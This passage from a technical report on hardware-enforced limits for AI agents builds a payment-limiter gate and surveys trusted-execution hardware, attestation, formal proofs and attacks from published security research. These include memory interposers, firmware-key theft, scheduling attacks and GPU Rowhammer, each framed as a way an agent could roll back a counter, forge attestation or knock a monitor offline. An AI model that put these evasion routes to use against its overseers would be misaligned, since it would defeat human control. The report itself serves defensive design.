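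One objection is that a client may never learn that its request succeeded. With three replicas, an honest one and a malicious one can approve a payment, after which the malicious one stays silent. The client then gets only one answer but needs two that match. Bessani and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that some systems with 3*f* + 1 replicas share it. They propose that replicas forward each decision to the others, which they calculate would increase the number of messages by 2% for *f* = 10 if the system handles requests in batches of 500.

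Gupta and colleagues also pointed out that many of these systems ran their counters in SGX enclaves, which are vulnerable to rollback. If a malicious replica can set its counter back from 100 to 99, it can vote a second time under number 100. Bessani and colleagues reply that the enclave can keep the counter and its signing key only in memory. A restart then destroys the key, and the replica counts as failed until an administrator checks it and sets it up again. This protects the payments, but a power cut that hits more than *f* replicas halts the service. Bessani and colleagues also concede that earlier work with SGX had mostly left the rollback problem unsolved.

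The third objection, that a single counter forces a replica to handle messages one at a time, seems the weakest. A replica can use several counters and give each a separate share of the requests.

Neither number of replicas is enough if more than *f* of them fail together. An agent that finds a flaw in the gate's software can exploit it on every replica that runs the same software. Bessani and colleagues note that replicas therefore have to differ, and they want fewer replicas partly because this diversity is limited and costly.

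### Which parts of the limiter should be irreversible

Three parts of the payment limiter need protection from rollback.

| Part | Hardware | Who may reset it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payments made | Monotonic counter | Nobody |
| Stop flag | One-way latch that survives a power cut | The operator |
| Lowest acceptable rule version | Monotonic counter | Nobody |

To grant another 100 payments, the operator should raise the limit to 200 instead of resetting the counter. If anyone could reset the counter, an attacker with that person's credentials could do it repeatedly. If the limit is part of the signed rule file, the version counter also keeps the agent from restoring an older file with a higher limit. If new rules are faulty, the operator can reissue the old ones under a higher version number.

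The stop flag has to be reversible, or one false alarm would end the agent's work for good. Many latches clear when the machine restarts, so an agent that can crash the machine could clear a flag stored in one. If the hardware has only latches of this kind, the gate can start in the stopped state and wait for the operator's permission after every restart.

The agent could also record the operator's signed command to clear the flag and replay it after the next stop. A third counter, which goes up with every stop, prevents this. Each signed command includes the number of the stop it clears, so the gate ignores a command for stop 3 once the counter has reached 4.

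## Separating the monitor from the software it watches

A monotonic counter keeps the payment count from going down, but the gate that reads the counter is still a program. Where that program runs determines how much of the machine an attacker must control to alter it, how much of the agent's activity it can observe, and whether it can stop a payment.

| Location | What an attacker must compromise to alter it | What it can observe | What it can stop | Cost |
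| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same process as the agent | The agent's own program | Every call and variable in that program | Calls that pass through it | A function call per check |
| Separate process | The operating system, or an account with power over the process | Requests sent to it | Actions that need its password | Messages between processes |
| Kernel | The kernel or any driver in it | System calls, files, network traffic | Any system call, or the whole program | Little time, but a bug can crash the machine |
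| Hypervisor | The hypervisor | Memory and device traffic of the virtual machine, without their meaning | The whole virtual machine | Some slowdown of everything inside it |
| Enclave | The enclave's code or the processor's protection | Only what the operating system delivers | Only actions that need a key it holds | Slow entry and exit, adapted software |
| Secure world | The secure world's software | The normal world's memory, and its own devices | Its own devices, and the normal world if it has a timer | Special firmware, time on a shared core |
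| Separate processor | That processor's software | Whatever its wires carry | Any network, power or reset line it controls | Extra hardware and software to maintain |

A gate inside the agent's process can read the payee and the amount directly. A hypervisor has access to memory pages and network packets, often encrypted, and must infer from them that the agent is paying $40 to Acme. Moving a monitor farther from the agent therefore usually makes the monitor harder to alter but also makes the agent's actions harder to interpret. If the operating system is hostile, the first three locations offer no protection.

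### How the processor checks an access

With ordinary memory protection, the processor looks up each address in the page table and raises a page fault if the page's permissions or the current privilege level forbid the access. The operating system writes that table, so an attacker who controls the operating system can change the table to allow any access. TrustZone, SGX, SEV-SNP and TDX each add a check against a record that this attacker can't edit.

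Arm's TrustZone divides a chip into a secure world and a normal world, and the main operating system runs in the normal one. Every access to memory or a device carries a bit that shows which world it came from. Filters in front of the memory and the devices compare this bit with settings that only secure software can change, and they reject normal-world access to anything marked secure. Chip designers can also give the secure world a timer that normal software can't switch off, which lets the secure code take back the core at regular intervals.

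Intel's SGX protects part of a single program. For an access to an enclave's page, according to *AsyncShock* (Weichbrodt, Kurmus and colleagues, 2016), the processor makes three checks:

1. It checks the page table as usual, and raises a fault if the table forbids the access.
2. It checks whether the core is running in enclave mode. If not, a read returns only a dummy value and a write has no effect.
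3. It checks the page against the Enclave Page Cache Map, a second list of permissions that the operating system can't modify.

The operating system can therefore take permissions away from an enclave but can't give itself any.

AMD's SEV-SNP protects a whole virtual machine, the guest, from the hypervisor. The processor encrypts the guest's memory with a key that the hypervisor doesn't have. Encryption alone would not prevent a rollback attack on the payment counter, because a hostile hypervisor could write back an old encrypted page. AMD's white paper (2020) therefore adds the goal that a guest reading a private page must get either the value it last wrote there or an exception.

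To achieve this, the processor keeps a Reverse Map Table with one entry for each 4-kilobyte page of memory. When the guest accesses a private page, the processor does the following:

1. It translates the program's address into the address that the guest regards as physical, and then into the real physical address.
2. It looks up the table's entry for the real page.
3. It checks that the page belongs to this guest, that the entry lists the same guest address, and that the guest has validated the page.
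4. If any check fails, it denies the access and raises an exception.

The hypervisor can write only to pages that the table lists as its own. It can assign a page to a guest through a special instruction, but the guest must accept the page with another instruction before using it. The hypervisor therefore can't quietly substitute an old page for a new one. The table depends on a separate security processor to set it up. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) broke SEV-SNP through a flaw in that step.

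Intel's TDX also protects virtual machines but does more of the work in software. A program called the TDX Module runs in a special processor mode, in memory that neither the hypervisor nor any device can reach. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes two sets of address tables. The processor uses one that the hypervisor controls for memory the guest shares with the outside, and one that the module maintains for the guest's private memory. The processor encrypts the private memory with the guest's own key. The hypervisor can change the private table only by calling the module.

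These protections can also hinder a monitor. If the agent runs in a confidential virtual machine, a monitor in the hypervisor can't read its memory. Weichbrodt and colleagues warned that malware inside an enclave would be invisible to security software in the operating system. The monitor can still stop the agent, because SEV-SNP guarantees that the hypervisor can terminate a guest at any time without the guest's cooperation.

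### What attestation proves

Before an operator trusts a gate in an enclave with the password for the payment service, she needs to know that the enclave really contains the gate. Remote attestation provides the evidence in five steps:

1. The operator sends a nonce.
2. The processor or its trusted firmware has already computed a digest of the gate's code and starting data while loading them, and has kept it where no other software can change it.
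3. The trusted hardware or firmware signs the digest, the nonce and its own version numbers with a key that the chip's manufacturer certifies.
4. The operator checks the manufacturer's certificate and compares the digest with that of the gate she approved.
5. If everything matches, she sends the password, encrypted so that only this enclave can read it.

If the agent had altered the gate before it loaded, the digest would differ and the gate would never receive the password. The version numbers matter because old firmware may have known flaws. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) explains that each trusted component of TDX has such a number, from the module and its loaders to the processor.

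The digest identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is correct. Suppose a programmer wrote the gate's test so that it still permits a payment when the counter is at 100. That gate allows 101 payments, yet its attestation is valid, so somebody has to examine the code before approving its digest. The digest also doesn't cover anything that happens after loading.

The same limit applies to AI models. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) says that nobody can tell whether a developer has deployed the same model that met its safety requirements. Attestation could show this, since a digest of the model's parameters identifies the model, but it could not show that the requirements were adequate.

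### The operating system still controls the schedule

Enclaves and confidential virtual machines protect secrets and keep data from being altered, but they don't guarantee that the protected code will run. AMD excludes availability from its threat model because a malicious hypervisor can always keep a guest from running. The TDX assessment excludes it for the same reason, and Weichbrodt and colleagues ignore threats to availability in SGX because the operating system can stop an enclave's threads. A customer who wants to hide data from a cloud provider can tolerate this gap, but an attacker may be able to defeat a safety mechanism just by keeping it from running.

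The operating system also carries the enclave's messages. An SGX enclave can't make system calls, so the untrusted program around it makes them for it. An SEV-SNP guest exchanges network and disk data through unencrypted shared pages, and AMD advises guests to encrypt this data themselves. Encryption and authentication keep the operating system from reading or forging messages, but it can still delay or drop them.

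An operating system that controls the schedule can exploit bugs in an enclave as well as stop it. Weichbrodt and colleagues studied bugs that do harm only if one thread pauses at the wrong moment, which rarely happens by chance. They removed permissions in the page table so that the enclave faulted when it reached a chosen page. The operating system could then pause that thread for as long as the researchers liked and let another thread run. Their tool reliably exploited both kinds of bug they tried on two types of Intel processor. One kind was a check-to-use gap, and the other let them take control of a small test enclave.

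The gate's compare-and-swap loop would still give the right count, however long any copy of the gate pauses. But copying a request into private memory needs care. Intel's development kit automatically copied simple arguments into the enclave, but if an argument contained a pointer, the data it pointed to stayed outside, where the attacker could still change it.

*Game of Threads* (Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues, 2020) shows that an attack can succeed even when the enclave's code has no bug in the usual sense. The attack targets a fast way of training machine-learning models, in which several threads update one model without waiting for each other. Each thread calculates a correction from the model's current parameters and then applies it. The threads normally run at similar speeds, so a correction is only slightly out of date when it is applied. An attacker who controls when threads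 run can hold one back early in training, when corrections are large, and release it late, when they should be small.

On a standard image-recognition task, one version of the attack could reduce a trained model to the accuracy it had before training. Another made the model assign the attacker's chosen label to up to about 40% of the test images, compared with about 10% normally. The researchers attacked ordinary training code and used an SGX machine only to confirm their assumptions about scheduling. But attestation would not have detected the attack, because it changes neither the code nor the training data. Making the threads wait for one another gives the same training result under any schedule, but it slows training.

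### AEX-Notify

When an interrupt arrives, SGX saves the enclave's state in protected memory and hands control to the operating system. The enclave later continues from the same point, and the original design does not notify it of the interruption. Attackers used this to interrupt enclaves after every instruction. By counting or timing the instructions, they worked out which path the code took and used that to recover secret keys.

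*AEX-Notify* (Constable, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2023) is a change to the processor that lets an enclave register a routine to run each time the enclave resumes after an interrupt. Constable and colleagues wrote a routine that finds the next instruction and loads everything it needs into the cache. The instruction then finishes so quickly that a timer interrupt is unlikely to land on it. The routine can handle 98% of the instructions in the 106 SGX programs they examined. Intel, where several of the researchers worked, has adopted the extension.

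Dutly, Groschupp and colleagues (2025), in *AEX-NStep*, got around AEX-Notify. They ran a second thread on the enclave's core to detect when the protective routine had finished, and slowed the enclave down by disabling caches. They could no longer reliably stop the enclave after exactly one instruction, but in one test they did so with a probability of 45%. With a second technique, they timed interrupts to land only when the code took the longer of two paths, and so recovered a secret signing key from an enclave that used AEX-Notify. If the gate signs payments with such a key, an agent that recovers it can sign payments without the gate. The attack requires hyperthreading, which lets two threads share a core, so turning hyperthreading off would help.

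Other platforms have the same problem. *SEV-Step* (2023) reports that Intel designed TDX with defences against single-stepping, while AMD's SEV has no trusted layer between hypervisor and guest. According to Dutly and colleagues, later work defeated TDX's defences.

AEX-Notify also does not address much of the scheduling problem. Constable and colleagues exclude interruption through page faults, the method used in *AsyncShock*. A gate could perhaps use its own routine to restart its checks after every interruption, much as GAROTA restarts its trusted code after a reset. But the routine runs only when the enclave resumes, and the operating system decides whether that happens. *Avoiding Leakage and Synchronization Attacks Through Enclave-Side Preemption Control* earlier explored giving enclaves some control over when an interruption takes effect.

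### Confidential computing on GPUs

A gate that only counts payments can run on an ordinary processor. If the gate instead uses a language model to judge whether a payment looks suspicious, it will probably need a graphics processor (GPU), and the protection has to cover the GPU too.

Nvidia introduced this protection with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The GPU works with a confidential virtual machine on the main processor, and the hardware encrypts commands and data sent between them. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100's memory and its direct links to other GPUs remain unprotected. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts those links. Attestation involves two signed reports, an Intel or AMD report for the virtual machine and an Nvidia report for the GPU.

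Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* says they do, and so does *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). *CloakLM* (2026) says that on both Hopper and Blackwell the hardware controls access to the memory but stores its contents unencrypted, because encryption would slow every access. Asad and Grunseid measured almost no slowdown of computation on the GPU, which is consistent with *CloakLM*'s account but doesn't prove it. The difference matters mainly for attackers with physical access to the chips. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes Nvidia's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, which may be why outsiders disagree.

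The performance overhead varies widely with the workload. Every row below except the last comes from Asad and Grunseid's tests on Blackwell B200 GPUs with TDX. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and assumed the system was secure.

| Workload | Cost of protection |
| --- | --- |
| Large language model on 4 GPUs, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 1.5% |
| Same model on 8 GPUs, same length | About 3% |
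| Same model on 8 GPUs, answers of 256 tokens | About 14% |
| One GPU with standard software | 35–39% |
| One GPU with modified software | Under 1% |
| Training on 8 GPUs | 10–13%, or 24% with one 8-bit number format |
| One H100 that keeps swapping models in and out | Throughput 31–41% lower |

Much of the slowdown comes from sending commands to the GPU, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer under protection. In a synthetic test, producing one token took 181 commands, and protection made this step 2.4 times as long. When the software recorded all the commands in advance and submitted them together, the step took only 4% longer. Recording commands in advance can't reduce the overhead of traffic between GPUs, which the hardware encrypts throughout, so protection still slows training substantially.

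The H100 figure follows from *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), which found throughput 45–70% higher without protection. Every swap sends a whole model through the encrypted connection. A monitor that keeps one model loaded avoids this slowdown.

Protection also removes some functions. On Asad and Grunseid's system, GPUs in different machines could exchange data only through the main processors. Protected mode disables detailed profiling of the GPU because the measurements could leak secrets. An outside monitor that relied on those measurements to track what an AI model was doing would lose them.

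### The gate in an enclave and on a separate processor

The Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security built a demonstration in which an AI model, a usage meter and an off-switch all run inside an Intel enclave. The model's owner can lease it to someone who runs it on an untrusted machine. If the borrower refuses to run the enclave, he cannot use the model. The developers caution that the demonstration runs on slow general-purpose processors and still needs protection from certain hardware attacks.

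The payment limiter can use the same principle if the enclave holds the only key that the bank accepts. A hostile operating system can keep the gate from running, but it can't make a payment without the gate. If the operating system holds the key and only queries the enclave for a decision, it can still make payments that the enclave rejected.

A separate processor, such as a small board between the computer and the network, can also enforce the limit. The board holds the key and receives requests from the computer over a cable. The operator's stop switch connects directly to the board.

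| What the hostile operating system does | Gate in an enclave | Gate on a separate processor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tries to overwrite the gate or its running counter | The processor blocks it | It has no access |
| Pays without asking the gate | The bank refuses, because the key is missing | The bank refuses, for the same reason |
| Never runs the gate | No payments go out | It can't stop the gate |
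| Discards the operator's stop command | The gate continues up to the limit | The command arrives by its own wire |
| Holds back a signed payment until after the stop | The payment may go out late | It never handles signed payments |

Both gates can therefore still block the 101st payment, if the enclave's count is also stored in a counter that survives restarts and can't be rolled back. They differ when the operator wants to stop the agent after payment 42. If the operating system discards her message, the command never reaches the enclave, which may approve 58 more payments.

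The operator can reduce this number by granting permission in small portions, as Cider does with its tickets. For example, she could sign permission for ten payments at a time and grant the next ten only after the gate sends a signed report that it has used the previous ten. If she decides to stop at payment 42, the gate can continue only to payment 50, because she grants no new permission. An expiry time on each signed payment would limit how long the operating system could hold it back, if the bank checks the time.

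This works because a payment can't go through without the gate. But an enclave is unsuitable for a mechanism that has to act, such as the circuit that shuts off the Therac-25's beam, because the beam would stay on if the operating system paused the enclave at the critical moment. A separate processor with its own power supply and a line to the beam's switch could still turn the beam off.

Some auxiliary processors aren't truly separate from the main one, because they share memory with it or accept new firmware from it. If the operating system can replace the board's firmware, it can remove the limit. If it can only reset the board or cut its power, it can stop all payments but can't make an extra one, as long as the board's counter and stop flag survive the restart.

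## How hardware guarantees are proved and how they fail

Wherever the gate runs, its limit of 100 payments depends on the hardware working as its manufacturer describes. Four kinds of evidence can support that description: formal proof, evaluation by an independent laboratory, a published design that outsiders can inspect, and testing, including attempts to break the product. None of them covers everything, and researchers published a series of successful attacks in 2025 and 2026.

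### The seL4 proof

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system core reduced to a few basic functions. On a machine that runs it, the agent and the gate could be two separate programs, and seL4 would keep the agent out of the gate's memory. In 2009 its developers completed a proof of functional correctness, which means that the specification allows everything the C code can do. A program called Isabelle/HOL checked every step. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) puts the kernel at about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. It points out that complex parts such as memory management sit outside the kernel, where the proof doesn't reach.

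A similar proof for the gate would start from a specification that includes *n* ≤ 100. Unlike attestation, it would catch the faulty gate that still permits a payment when the counter stands at 100. But if someone typed 1,000 into the specification by mistake, a gate that allowed 1,000 payments would be provably correct.

The survey estimates the effort at about 22 person-years overall, while *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) gives about 12 person-years and $350 per line of code, or roughly $3 million in total. The survey's figure probably includes general proof tools that other projects can reuse. At $350 per line, proving a 200-line gate would cost $70,000. It might well cost less, because studies of the seL4 proofs found that proof length grows with the square of the size of the statement being proved, so a statement one tenth as long should need a proof about one hundredth as long.

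*QED at Large* (2020) cites seL4 researchers who judged the method feasible for systems of around 10,000 lines. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) lists verification work on several other kernels, including PikeOS and INTEGRITY-178B.

Changing the code also takes a lot of work. When the seL4 team added one feature to the kernel, re-verification took about a person-year, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). The paper describes the work required before recent advances in AI, which may have reduced it. It also cites a 1979 critique by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, who thought verification was hopeless because real software keeps changing. The payment gate can largely avoid this problem because everyday changes are made in the rule file, not in the proved code.

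The proof also has assumptions. *HYDRA* (2017), which builds remote attestation on top of seL4, lists them:

- The hardware follows its specification, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The code that starts the kernel is correct.
- The kernel's assembly code is correct, and so is its handling of caches and address translation.
- Direct memory access is off, or the devices that use it are trustworthy.
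- There are no timing side channels.

Attackers have since broken most of these assumptions on other systems. GhostRace, for example, leaks data through timing.

### Arm's confidential computing firmware

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture protects virtual machines, which Arm calls realms, from the hypervisor. The hardware isolates their memory from everything else, and firmware called the Realm Management Monitor manages which memory belongs to which realm. In 2022 researchers at Columbia University and Arm, among them Xupeng Li and Jason Nieh, published a machine-checked proof that an early version of this firmware protects the secrecy and integrity of a realm's data against a hostile hypervisor. The proof allows for several cores running the firmware at once and seeing one another's writes out of order, whereas seL4's original proof covered only a single core.

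In work published in 2023, a team at Arm used theorem proving and model checking on the firmware's specification and a prototype, but tested its concurrent behaviour instead of proving it. They did this while the specification and code were still changing, so the checks could influence the design. This gives less certainty than a complete proof of the code, but it avoids proving a finished product that later changes.

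Both efforts depend on a model of the processor. If a real chip fails to separate memory as the model describes, the realm is exposed even though the proof is still valid. GAROTA's proof also depends on a processor model.

### Certificates, open designs and tests

The Common Criteria, an international standard, is one of two common certification schemes for security hardware. An accredited laboratory checks a product against a document that lists the product's security claims and the threats it should withstand. Assurance levels run from EAL1 to EAL7, and only the highest require formal methods. A higher level means the laboratory checked the claims more thoroughly, but the claims themselves may be modest, so a buyer has to check which attackers the document leaves out.

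FIPS 140-3 is a US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the components that hold keys and compute with them. It has four levels. Level 2 requires visible evidence of tampering, and the higher levels require the module to respond to tampering, for instance by erasing its keys. A certified module could protect the key that the gate uses to sign payments, but its certificate would not cover the gate's own checks. If the module signs whatever it receives, it would also sign the 101st payment.

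Certification can also miss a flaw in the part it covers. In 2017, researchers found that a cryptographic library in Infineon chips produced weak RSA keys. An attacker could derive the private key from the public key alone with a practical amount of computation. Products with this library, including TPMs and identity cards, held certificates under the Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of the current standard.

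Open designs make it easier to find such flaws. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) wanted to examine how Intel and AMD check the configuration of the interconnect, the network inside a processor that links its cores to memory and devices. They gave up on Intel because its checks are proprietary and undocumented. AMD offered documentation and open-source reference code, so they studied AMD and found a serious flaw. This openness may partly explain the larger number of recent attacks on AMD's protection.

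Testing can show that an attack works, but a failed attack is weak evidence that a better one would also fail. Most knowledge of the failures below comes from researchers who attacked finished products.

### A circuit board between processor and memory

An attack threatens the payment limiter only if the agent can get the access the attack needs. Three attacks from 2025 need physical access. In each, someone inserts an interposer, a small circuit board, between a server's processor and its memory.

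On servers, SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP all use deterministic encryption for protected memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that encrypting the same data at the same address with the same key always gives the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to the original data. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers varied the encryption on every write, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up this variation to protect up to 1 terabyte on servers.

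| Attack | Memory type | Protection broken | Cost of equipment | What the attacker gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 | SGX | Under $1,000 | The machine's attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys and other secret keys |

The board used in the Battering RAM attack changes the signals to memory, so that the processor reaches protected data through an address that should lead elsewhere. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack, says it leaves no trace and that maintenance staff at a data centre could carry it out. Intel and AMD had released updates to fix an earlier attack by the same team, but Battering RAM exploits the design of the hardware.

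WireTap, a passive attack, extracted an SGX attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the researchers built the board used in the attack from second-hand electronics.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to DDR5, the memory of current servers. Earlier work had priced such equipment at around $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the operating system (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025), which is no obstacle to someone who owns the machine. Accounts of the time required range from three minutes in that article to about 15 in the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

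Chuang and colleagues could use a stolen attestation key to sign a report for any software on any computer, and the report received Intel's highest trust status. They also passed off an Nvidia GPU attestation from another machine as their own. In the limiter's case, the operator would check a forged report that an enclave contained her gate, find no flaw, and send the payment password to a program with no limit.

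Intel states that this encryption does not protect against replay by an attacker with physical access, so the running count is also at risk. Someone with a suitable interposer might restore the ciphertext from when the counter stood at 40. If the enclave keeps the count only in its own memory, the count would then return to 40 and omit any payments the agent had made since.

Existing chips have no complete fix. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption. It recommends an integrity-checking mode, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, against attacks like Battering RAM. But *TEE.fail* (2025) describes Battering RAM and WireTap as specific to third-generation machines, whose owners would have to buy new ones to get this mode. Integrity checking also can't detect a board that only reads memory traffic, since it alters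 nothing.

### Attacks through privileged software

An agent that has taken over a machine's software can't physically tamper with the hardware, but it may be able to do everything a system administrator can. A mechanism that must survive software compromise therefore has to withstand attacks that require only administrator access.

RMPocalypse broke the Reverse Map Table, the record that keeps a hypervisor out of a SEV-SNP guest's memory. The table is in ordinary memory, and its own entries protect it once they exist. While AMD's security processor fills the table in, a temporary barrier has to keep other cores out. Schlüter and Shinde found that the barrier checked writes as they reached memory, but the table's checks applied earlier, before data entered a core's cache. Neither protection checked data that was already in the cache when the table's checks replaced the barrier.

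This is a check-to-use gap inside the processor. A single 8-byte write through it disabled the whole table, which let the hypervisor read and change a guest's memory and forge its attestation. A gate in such a guest could no longer protect its secret key or its counter. The attack worked every time and affected all three processor generations with SEV-SNP, Zen 3 to Zen 5. AMD has released fixes, according to The Hacker News (2025).

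FABRICKED attacked the same table through the interconnect. The security processor sets the routing rules for memory, while the computer's startup firmware sets those for devices. AMD doesn't trust the startup firmware, and nothing checks its signature. On the real chip, the device rules took priority even for security-critical data, which goes to memory and should follow the memory rules. Schlüter and colleagues used this to divert the security processor's writes away from the table. They ran a victim's virtual machine in debug mode and forged attestation reports. AMD acknowledged the flaw after the researchers reported it in August 2025.

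This is a direct counterexample to the assumption that hardware follows its specification. Even a careful proof of AMD's firmware would have relied on the documented routing and missed the flaw.

EntrySign was a flaw in how AMD processors check updates to microcode, the firmware that determines how some instructions work. The processors accept an update only if it carries AMD's signature. The check relied on CMAC, a function that resists forgery only while its key stays secret, and researchers at Google obtained the key. An administrator could then load any microcode and, as Rizzo, Janke and colleagues wrote, "modify the behavior of x86 instructions". In Google's demonstration, the instruction that supplies random numbers always returned 4. If the gate relied on this instruction for its nonces, every nonce would be the same, and the agent could reuse old approvals.

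The first advisory, which Openwall (2025) reproduces, covered Zen 1 to Zen 4, and the researchers later extended the attack to Zen 5. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) says that a complete fix requires a firmware update from the computer's manufacturer and ordinary operating-system updates are not enough.

Severity ratings can understate how much a flaw matters to a hardware safety mechanism, which exists to protect against attackers who already have high privileges. RMPocalypse scored 6.0 out of 10, and EntrySign's rating lists high privileges as a requirement for the attack. That requirement is reassuring for most users, because someone with such privileges can already do great damage.

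### A stolen root seed

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, went after the secret from which an AMD processor derives its attestation keys. AMD designed the derivation so that old, flawed firmware can't pose as new firmware. A chip starts with a secret root seed and hashes it repeatedly:

T₂₅₅ = root seed

Tᵢ₋₁ = H(Tᵢ)

Firmware with security version *v* receives keys derived from T*ᵥ*. Version 5 firmware can compute T₄ from T₅, but not T₆, because nobody can run the hash function backwards. An attacker who breaks into version 5 can therefore sign reports for version 5 and below. A verifier who requires version 6 should be safe.

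This only works if the root seed stays secret. Shen and Qin examined EPYC Milan, the first server generation with SEV-SNP. They ran their own code on its security processor by exploiting a firmware decryption flaw that AMD had mentioned in a 2021 bulletin without technical details. They then found that the fuse controller blocked reads of sensitive fuses but did not properly restrict writes, which let them recover the root seed and with it the key for any firmware version.

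The attack needs full control of the server's software, including the ability to replace the board's firmware, but no physical access. It also shows that an attacker may be able to burn more fuses, even though nobody can unburn one. If the limiter recorded each payment by burning a fuse, an agent with write access could use up the budget but couldn't lower the count. An unauthorized write may be far worse if the fuse selects which public key the processor trusts.

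### Bit flips from an ordinary program

A program needs no special privilege to carry out a Rowhammer attack. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the chips refresh every row of cells many times a second. When a program accesses one row very rapidly, neighbouring rows lose charge faster, and some of their bits can flip before the next refresh.

Suppose the payment counter is at 99, or 01100011 in binary. If the bit worth 64 flips, the counter drops to 35 and the agent can make 64 more payments. Memory protection doesn't prevent this because no program wrote to the counter, so there was no access to block.

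Researchers have known about Rowhammer on main processors for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (2025) presented the first such attack on Nvidia GPUs, which reduced the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%. A single bit flip can do a lot of harm to a model because, in the common 16-bit floating-point format, flipping the top exponent bit turns a parameter of 0.5 into 32,768. If the gate used a language model to spot suspicious payments, the agent might damage that model from another program on the same GPU. Attestation wouldn't reveal the damage because the bits flip after the model is loaded.

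GPUHammer and two later attacks, GeForge and GPUBreach, caused few bit flips. GDDRHammer caused more. Lin, Qu and colleagues then found a far more effective access pattern (*GPUThor*, 2026). All five attacks used the same GPU model, Nvidia's RTX A6000.

| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte |
| --- | --- |
| GPUHammer | 16 |
| GeForge | 18 |
| GPUBreach | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 |

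A risk estimate based on the first result would have been off by a factor of about 7,000. Another model, the A5000, reached 377,552 bit flips per gigabyte, close to the worst results on main processors.

Nvidia recommends error-correcting memory as a defence. It stores extra bits that let the GPU correct one flipped bit in a block and detect two, but three flips can cause a wrong correction. Error correction had stopped the earlier attacks because they rarely flipped more than one bit in the same block. With it turned off, Lin and colleagues found 387 double flips and 2 triple flips on four models of GPU.

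They then turned it on for the A6000. Uncorrectable errors occurred about once an hour, and each one made the GPU unusable until a reset, which can take up to 20 minutes on a cloud system. An attacker could use these errors to keep a monitoring model offline. The attack also let an unprivileged program take full control of the machine, partly because the GPU stops about 10 milliseconds after a double flip is detected, and the attacker's program can use the corrupted data before then.

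Nvidia learned of the attack in April 2026 and asked the researchers to wait until 25 August, when it planned to issue a security notice. The results cover workstation GPUs with GDDR6 memory. Data-centre models such as the H100 use a different type of memory, so the flip rates may not carry over. The researchers could test error correction on only one of the four models, because the cloud provider that rented them the others didn't let them enable it. Customers of that provider can't use the recommended defence either.

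### Firmware and its update path

Much of what people call hardware is protected software. AMD's security processor runs firmware, its main cores run microcode, and Intel's TDX depends on a software module. Whoever can replace this code can change what the hardware guarantees. The trusted computing base therefore includes the update path, the signature check, the signing key and the company that holds the key.

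EntrySign and the theft of the root seed both support this. In each case, the attacker got unauthorized code accepted in a place that other protections depended on. RMPocalypse supports it for a different reason, since AMD could fix the flaw only because the update path existed. A limiter on a separate board has the same problem if it accepts firmware from the agent's computer.

Signed updates are as open to rollback as the limiter's saved files. When news of EntrySign first spread on a security mailing list, one reader asked whether an attacker could bypass the fix by going back to older code, and the answer was "I'm not sure yet". The fuses that block old firmware can prevent this if the fixed part of the chip checks them correctly.

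A simple latch or a circuit like GAROTA's contains no firmware, so there is no update path to attack, but also no way to correct a flaw in it once it is built.

### Rare faults that last

The record only partly supports the common view that moving from software to hardware trades many repairable faults for a few that last as long as the chip.

| Failure | Remedy |
| --- | --- |
| Pentium F00F bug | Operating-system workaround within a week |
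| RMPocalypse | Fixes from AMD |
| EntrySign | Firmware update through the computer's manufacturer |
| Rowhammer on GPUs | Error correction, which GPUThor overcame |
| WireTap and TEE.fail | None on existing chips |

The first three were repairable, even though F00F was a fault in the silicon itself. The last two come from the physics of memory cells and from a fixed encryption circuit, and the warning about lasting faults applies to them. It probably also applies to a stolen root seed. If the seed is part of the silicon, no update can make it secret again, and a verifier would have to stop trusting that processor.

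It is also doubtful that flaws in complex hardware are rare. Between September 2025 and May 2026, researchers published at least four ways to break SEV-SNP: Battering RAM, RMPocalypse, TEE.fail and the theft of the root seed. An ordinary operating-system kernel has far more known flaws than that, but SEV-SNP is still complex. It combines a second processor, several layers of firmware, an encryption engine and a table covering all of memory. A circuit as small as GAROTA's has few places where a lasting fault could go unnoticed, and a designer can check it exhaustively. So the trade seems good for a counter or a latch but much less certain for a whole protected virtual machine.

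Even a repairable fault can remain unfixed for a long time, because a correction to AMD's firmware has to pass from AMD to the computer's manufacturer and then to the owner, who has to install it and restart the machine. In the meantime, the limiter's operator should refuse attestations from older firmware versions, though this will also lock out honest owners whose machines haven't yet been updated.

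### When physical attacks are out of scope

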